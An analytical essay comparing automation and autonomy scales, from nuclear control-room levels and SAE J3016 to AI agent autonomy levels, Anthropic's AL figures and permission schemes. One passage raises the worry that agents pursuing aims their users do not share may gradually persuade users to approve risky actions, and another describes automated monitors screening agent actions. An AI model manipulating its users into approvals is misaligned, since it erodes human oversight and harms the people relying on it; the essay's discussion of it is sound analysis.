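A level of automation describes who does a task. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observed that function allocation, supervisory control, adaptive automation and several related approaches all rely on levels of autonomy to assess the machine and divide the tasks. They argued that designers should instead start from interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other while they work together, and called this approach coactive design.

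In a 2012 report on military autonomy, the U.S. Defense Science Board called levels of autonomy attractive but unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues later returned to the subject in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*.

A level of automation can assign every task to either the person or the machine without giving the person what they need to do their share. The six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body, provide a simple example. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises and must take over immediately when necessary. *Unsafe At Any Level*, published in Communications of the ACM, compares this to a two-person assignment in which only one partner has the instructions. The second partner knows only that the first may fail at some point, that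 they must then finish the job without warning, and that any failure will be their fault.

In an interdependence analysis, the designer breaks a task into the capacities it requires. For each one, the designer records whether the party doing the work can manage alone, can manage but not reliably, needs help or cannot do it. The designer also records whether the other party's help would be useful, essential or impossible. From these entries, the designer works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other's work.

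A short version for the proposal to isolate generator B might look like this.

| Capacity | Can the computer do it? | How can the crew help? | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure radiation on four steam lines | Yes, but a monitor may be faulty | Compare the reading with other evidence | Original readings on the screen, and a way to mark a monitor as faulty |
| Identify the leaking generator | Yes, but not reliably | Check the diagnosis or correct it | The reasons for the diagnosis, and a way to choose another generator |
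| Close the steam valve | Yes, unless it sticks | Use a separate control | The valve's position, and a control that does not depend on the computer |
| Check a valve that has no position sensor | No | Send a worker to look, which is essential | A hold point, and a way to enter the worker's report |

Every row could be at the same level, operation by consent, but the computer needs different help in each. The last column is also close to a list of requirements, which a level number does not provide.

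While working on highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether a crew should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single one that coordinates the rest. They also had to decide whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation.

Analyzing each task separately is difficult because a plant has thousands of them, and the resulting tables would be long and hard to compare with those for another design. The designer also has to know what people and machines can do and how the work will flow, which may be unclear when a project begins. Critics of a single scale also disagree about the role of computers. Shneiderman rejected the idea of computers as "co-active partners" and wanted designers to treat them as tools under human responsibility.

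A designer can use the table without deciding whether a computer is a partner, because an operator needs to see a faulty reading either way. Interdependence means that a design is not necessarily complete once every task has an owner, but it does not rule out using levels to record who the owners are.

### Do designers allocate functions at all?

In the first issue of *Ergonomics in Design* in 1993, Robert Fuld, who had worked on nuclear control room design, criticised formal function allocation as a practical way to design anything. This step comes before any choice of automation level. In *The Future of Function Allocation*, Hancock and Scallen (1996) summarised his view that the process was problematic and frustrating, although major textbooks still promoted it. They were not surprised by his criticism but were concerned that nobody had answered it.

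A reactor supplier often starts from an earlier plant, existing equipment and a contract, rather than listing the functions and then deciding who performs each one, as textbooks describe. If the previous reactor had automatic pressuriser control, the new one will probably have it too, and an analyst who joins later may only write down the reasons for that choice. The 1983 nuclear study reported something similar in military procurement.

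Harold Price, who had helped write that study, acknowledged another weakness two years later. Allocation methods assumed that designers would have large amounts of human performance data calibrated to the conditions of each new design. Price wrote that such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning, who quote him, think his prediction has held for more than three decades.

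Fuld's objection weakens any claim that designers arrive at a good plant by working down a list of functions and levels. It is less of a problem for using function allocation in a review, because applicants must give the NRC the technical basis for each allocation even if the division of work came from an older reactor. A written allocation can expose a poor inherited choice, but it can also be a justification prepared after the decision.

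The older ideas persisted in nuclear work despite Fuld's criticism. *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation* cites him among those who still regard Fitts's list as a useful starting point, and notes that standards and guidelines have extended the list into more elaborate procedures.

### The defence in 2018

Many of these arguments appeared in a 2018 article by David Kaber and in replies from other specialists, published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World, Kaber himself listed several criticisms of levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and that they address the wrong design question. He still wanted to improve the levels by adding detailed descriptions of how people respond to each one.

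According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argued for keeping levels of automation because they are "handy" and because human factors specialists should be reluctant to discard them without a suitable replacement. Kaber also cited SAE's adoption of driving levels as evidence that engineers find such schemes useful.

There is good evidence that levels have become a common vocabulary, since 112 of the 123 works in the NRC review discussed them. The count somewhat overstates their dominance, because the reviewers looked for work on function allocation and levels and left out research on driving, where other frameworks are more common. A shared vocabulary also helps only if people mean the same thing by it, and the nuclear scales already define "consent" and "exception" differently.

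Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, later specified that levels belong at the start of the concept phase, when designers use them to identify feasible divisions of work and predict the results. Designers then use other methods to examine what automation can and should do, whether the machine has the necessary expertise, and what happens when it fails. They use coactive design during detailed design and again when testing prototypes.

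Listing options is a modest use of a scale, but it can prevent a team from settling on the first design that comes to mind. For the tube leak, a team working through the ten levels has to consider a shortlist, a recommendation, an approval and a timed veto. But a scale can leave options out. A team using the NRC's five levels might never consider a timed veto, because none of them clearly describes one. Projecting the results of each option is harder to defend, because it depends on the disputed evidence about performance.

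Sheridan defended the levels by repeating that they were never meant to guide design. He considered the levels of driving automation an example of a scale that did not suit its context. He also doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science, and expected the design of large systems to remain a matter of experience, art, and trial and error. This answers critics who fault the 1978 list for not showing which design to choose, but it gives no support to using a level as a design rule.

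Endsley thought levels of automation were useful but too narrow. Her model of how people oversee automation treats the level as one design choice among several, alongside the interface and the way people and automation interact. The NRC review describes an earlier framework by Hilburn, Parasuraman and two colleagues that also includes more than the level. It records who has authority, which corresponds to the traditional level of automation, as well as what triggers a change in the division of work, how the task is split, how often the automation changes state and how stable its decisions are.

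Kaber's argument that critics need a replacement is only partly convincing. His own summary of the debate includes several alternatives, though many need data that a team lacks at the start and, as he noted, some were still under development. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that critics do not need a replacement to reject a theory that fails. They are right about prediction, because a designer who relies on a wrong forecast may be worse off than one who tests the design without a forecast. But even if the objections are correct, a regulator and a supplier still need words for the difference between approval and veto.

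## Do autonomy levels for AI systems repeat the problem?

Newer scales for cars and AI systems appeared after much of the criticism of the older levels, so their designers had a chance to avoid the same faults. Together, these scales grade at least four things: capability (what a system can do), permission (what it is allowed to do), responsibility (whose job it is to act when something goes wrong) and supervision (how closely a person watches or approves the work). A computer might be capable of isolating generator B but have no permission to move a valve. A single number that mixes these four can mislead in the same way as the older levels.

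### Who takes over from an automated car?

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, is the current edition of the driving levels. According to the German standards body DIN, a successor to the equivalent international document is in preparation.

J3016 covers the moment-to-moment work of driving and leaves out choices such as the destination. The level depends on whether the driver or the system does each part of that work, and on whether the system is limited to certain conditions, such as motorways in heavy traffic.

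| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to events | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

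*Fallback* is the response when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the car is leaving the conditions the system was designed for. At level 3, the system asks the user to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The user then takes over or brings the car to a safe stop. Until then, the user need not supervise but must notice an obvious fault, such as a broken suspension part, even if the system makes no request.

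At level 4 the system must reach a stable, stopped condition by itself, and the person in the car is a passenger. A level 3 car that can pull over when the hard shoulder is clear stays at level 3, because it cannot do so in every case. Level 4 also shifts authority to the system, which may delay disengaging when the user asks, whereas a level 3 system disengages immediately.

J3016 usefully specifies who must act when the automation fails, which the ten levels leave out. A nuclear specification could do the same for a procedure computer that freezes, although a reactor has no equivalent of parking at the roadside, because it still produces heat after a trip and must be cooled.

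The roles in J3016 are technical, not legal, and come from the system's design, so a driver who ignores the road at level 1 still has the driver's role. SAE International also notes that nobody can determine a feature's level from observation alone. A level 3 label therefore records what the manufacturer expects of the user. It is not evidence that someone who has stopped watching the road can take over in several seconds. Bainbridge's doubts about sudden takeovers apply especially to level 3.

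SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking from its scale because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. A car that can brake hard on its own, but has no other automation, is therefore at level 0. This makes sense for a scale about who is driving, but one could object that it omits the automation with the most authority in an emergency. The same reasoning would exclude the reactor trip. The exclusion causes trouble only if a buyer or a lawmaker takes level 0 to mean that nothing in the car acts without the driver.

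J3016 avoids two faults of the older scales. A level applies to whichever feature is engaged, not to the whole car, so one car can have features at several levels. The levels also don't rank general capability. A level 4 shuttle may run only on one company's campus, while a level 3 feature may work on many motorways.

The levels do not depend on whether the system needs the driver's approval before it acts. A car that proposes to overtake and waits for the driver's confirmation could be at level 2, and so could one that overtakes without asking while the driver supervises.

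### Two scales from one nuclear regulator

The NRC's five control room levels describe who performs a task and who approves it. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 contains a second scale for AI in commercial nuclear activities. The agency called the levels on this second scale "notional".

| Number | AI plan | Control room scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | – |
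| 1 | *Insight.* AI assists human decisions, in uses that would not affect plant safety, security or control. | Manual operation |
| 2 | *Collaboration.* AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. | Shared operation |
| 3 | *Operation.* AI makes decisions and conducts operations under human oversight. | Operation by consent |
| 4 | *Fully autonomous.* AI operates without relying on human intervention or oversight. | Operation by exception |
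| 5 | – | Autonomous operation |

At level 3 of the AI plan, unlike level 3 of the control room scale, the machine makes the decision.

The AI plan has no separate level for operation by consent. Suppose a trained model proposes isolating generator B and closes the valve after the operator approves. This fits neither level 2, because the computer carries out the action, nor level 3, because the operator makes the final decision. The gap matters because the NRC expected higher levels to need more regulatory scrutiny. An applicant could cite the operator's check to argue for level 2, while a reviewer could argue for level 3 because the computer issues the command.

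The first two levels also differ in what is at stake. Business software that processed routine paperwork unchecked would probably be at level 1, since it would not affect the plant. Taking the stakes into account is a sensible way to decide where inspectors should spend their time, but it makes the level an unreliable measure of human supervision.

Unlike the older scales, the plan distinguishes *automation* from *autonomy*. It treats an automated system, such as the reactor protection system, as one that acts under rules written in advance. In an autonomous system, training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. A conventional trip would therefore be at level 0 of the plan, although it needs no approval. This separates whether a person approves an action from how engineers can check the logic behind it. Mixed designs are harder to classify because training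 determines only part of their behaviour, as when a trained model identifies the leaking generator and a fixed rule then closes its valve.

The NRC's newer plan, *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* (September 2025), covers goals, use cases and the agency's own progress in adopting AI. It has no heading for autonomy levels, so the earlier table seems to be the latest version.

### The user as approver

An AI agent is software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions such as browsing websites or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI agent. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role.

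- *L1, operator.* The user plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request, and carries out an action that it has suggested only after approval.
- *L2, collaborator.* Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- *L3, consultant.* The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
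- *L4, approver.* The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs something such as a password, or wants permission for a consequential action.
- *L5, observer.* The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L4 it plans and researches the report itself, asking the user for login details and confirmation of the format. At L5 it delivers a finished report. The model and its tools stay the same throughout, which shows that a designer can change autonomy without changing capability.

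Other AI scales tie autonomy to capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, Morris and colleagues suggested in 2023 that higher levels of autonomy come with progress in capability. Another scale in the compendium defines its first two levels by the range of tasks a system can perform and its top level partly by the absence of oversight. A system that can do many tasks but must ask before each one would be hard to place on that scale.

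Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. If controls depended on autonomy level alone, the calculator agent would face tighter controls than an L1 agent with access to a company's bank account.

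Approval covers every action the agent suggests at L1, but only exceptions at L4. The L4 "approver" therefore resembles an operator under the NRC's operation by exception, where the automation runs without the operator until it reaches a critical decision. Operation by consent has no clear place in these levels. For example, a procedure computer that plans the whole response to a tube leak but needs approval for every command does more planning than an L1 agent and needs approval more often than an L4 agent.

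At L4, someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. The user can list actions that need permission, much as a control room procedure can set its hold points in advance. For anything not on the list, the agent has to judge when to ask, which Feng and colleagues recognise may be difficult. They also worry that users may approve actions without checking, and that agents pursuing aims their users don't share may gradually persuade them to approve risky actions. This second problem has no counterpart in the tube leak, because a faulty radiation monitor does not adapt to the operator's habits.

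Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. One way to assess an agent would be to have it attempt a task alone, then with more and more help until it succeeds. Its level would depend on the least help it needed.

This test makes the level depend on capability again. An agent that is free to act alone but does the task badly would fail the first round and receive a lower level, although nothing makes it ask before acting. Developers would also have to submit evidence of how the agent behaves with users, which might show that the level is wrong. Without that evidence, a certificate could make an unreliable agent look well supervised.

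### Measuring how much work an AI does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published figures in September 2026 on how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the company used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that at AL5 the AI would also identify the problem and deploy the solution without human involvement.

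Anthropic rated 26 percent of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and none at AL5. It based these figures on internal records of completed work, whereas a J3016 level describes intended roles.

The figures are easy to misread. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Claude did about 90 percent of the work in "collaboration". But Raj's figure of more than 90 percent is the share at AL3 *or above*. It includes the 26 percent at AL4, which leaves more than 64 percent at AL3 itself.

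Rating tasks separately is better than giving the whole company one level. Envisioning describes a related Epoch AI taxonomy that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A total can still hide differences between these categories. Claude could reach 26 percent by leading about a quarter of every kind of work, or by leading most of the building and none of the deciding, which would leave people in charge of what to research.

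"Supervises" is also vague. At AL4 a person might approve each change beforehand, have a chance to stop it, or read about it the next day. On the 2000 version of the ten-level list, these would be levels 5, 6 and 7.

Anthropic's separate figures on monitoring are more informative about supervision. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action by the company's agents on the platform before it is executed. The company analysed more than a billion decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Permission to proceed therefore comes mostly from another machine, which AL4 neither requires nor rules out.

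### Permission and autonomy as separate dimensions

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes agents on more than one dimension. Its scheme, TGP, records what an agent has permission to do separately from how independently it may do it. The autonomy levels are:

- A0: observe only.
- A1: analyse, recommend or propose.
- A2: take a consequential action only after approval.
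- A3: act alone within set limits.
- A4: act alone and delegate limited authority to other agents.

A plant could use the two dimensions to give one agent different powers for different actions. The entries below are invented.

| Action | Permitted? | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Request maintenance on a faulty monitor | Yes | A3 |
| Isolate a steam generator | Yes | A2 |
| Change the reactor's trip limits | No | – |

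A2 matches operation by consent more closely than any level on the other AI scales, because the agent can carry out the action but must wait for approval. But A2 also allows "equivalent external confirmation" in place of human approval, so a specification for the tube leak would still have to require that a person approve the action.

The top of the autonomy scale also combines acting without approval with assigning work to others. An agent that needed approval for its own actions but could assign work to others would fit neither A2 nor A4. Treating delegation as a separate permission would solve this. The proposal does not present its levels as universal, which leaves room for such a change.

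### One arrangement, five descriptions

None of these scales gives each of the four stages its own level.

| Scale | What it mainly grades | How it treats the stages | What approval means |
|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 | Responsibility for driving and fallback | Separates vehicle control from responding to events, but combines detection with choosing a response | Not part of the definitions |
| NRC AI plan | Supervision, mixed with effects on safety | Separates recommending from acting | A person vets a recommendation and carries it out |
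| Feng and colleagues | Supervision, through the user's role | Combines them | At L1, permission for every suggested action; at L4, for exceptions |
| Epoch AI scale, as Anthropic used it | Amount of work and supervision | Combines them within each task | Not specified |
| TGP | Supervision, with permission recorded separately | Puts observing, analysing and acting in order on one scale | At A2, confirmation before a consequential action |

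The scales also have no level for a timed veto, although the 1978 list included a version of one. Their numbers, like those of the nuclear scales, are not interchangeable. At level 3, a J3016 system drives by itself while a user stays ready to take over, and an AI system under the NRC plan makes decisions under oversight. An L3 agent leads the work but consults its user, an AL3 system works under close direction, and an A3 agent acts without asking. A contract that called for "a level 3 agent" could therefore result in a system that works under close human direction or one that needs no approval.
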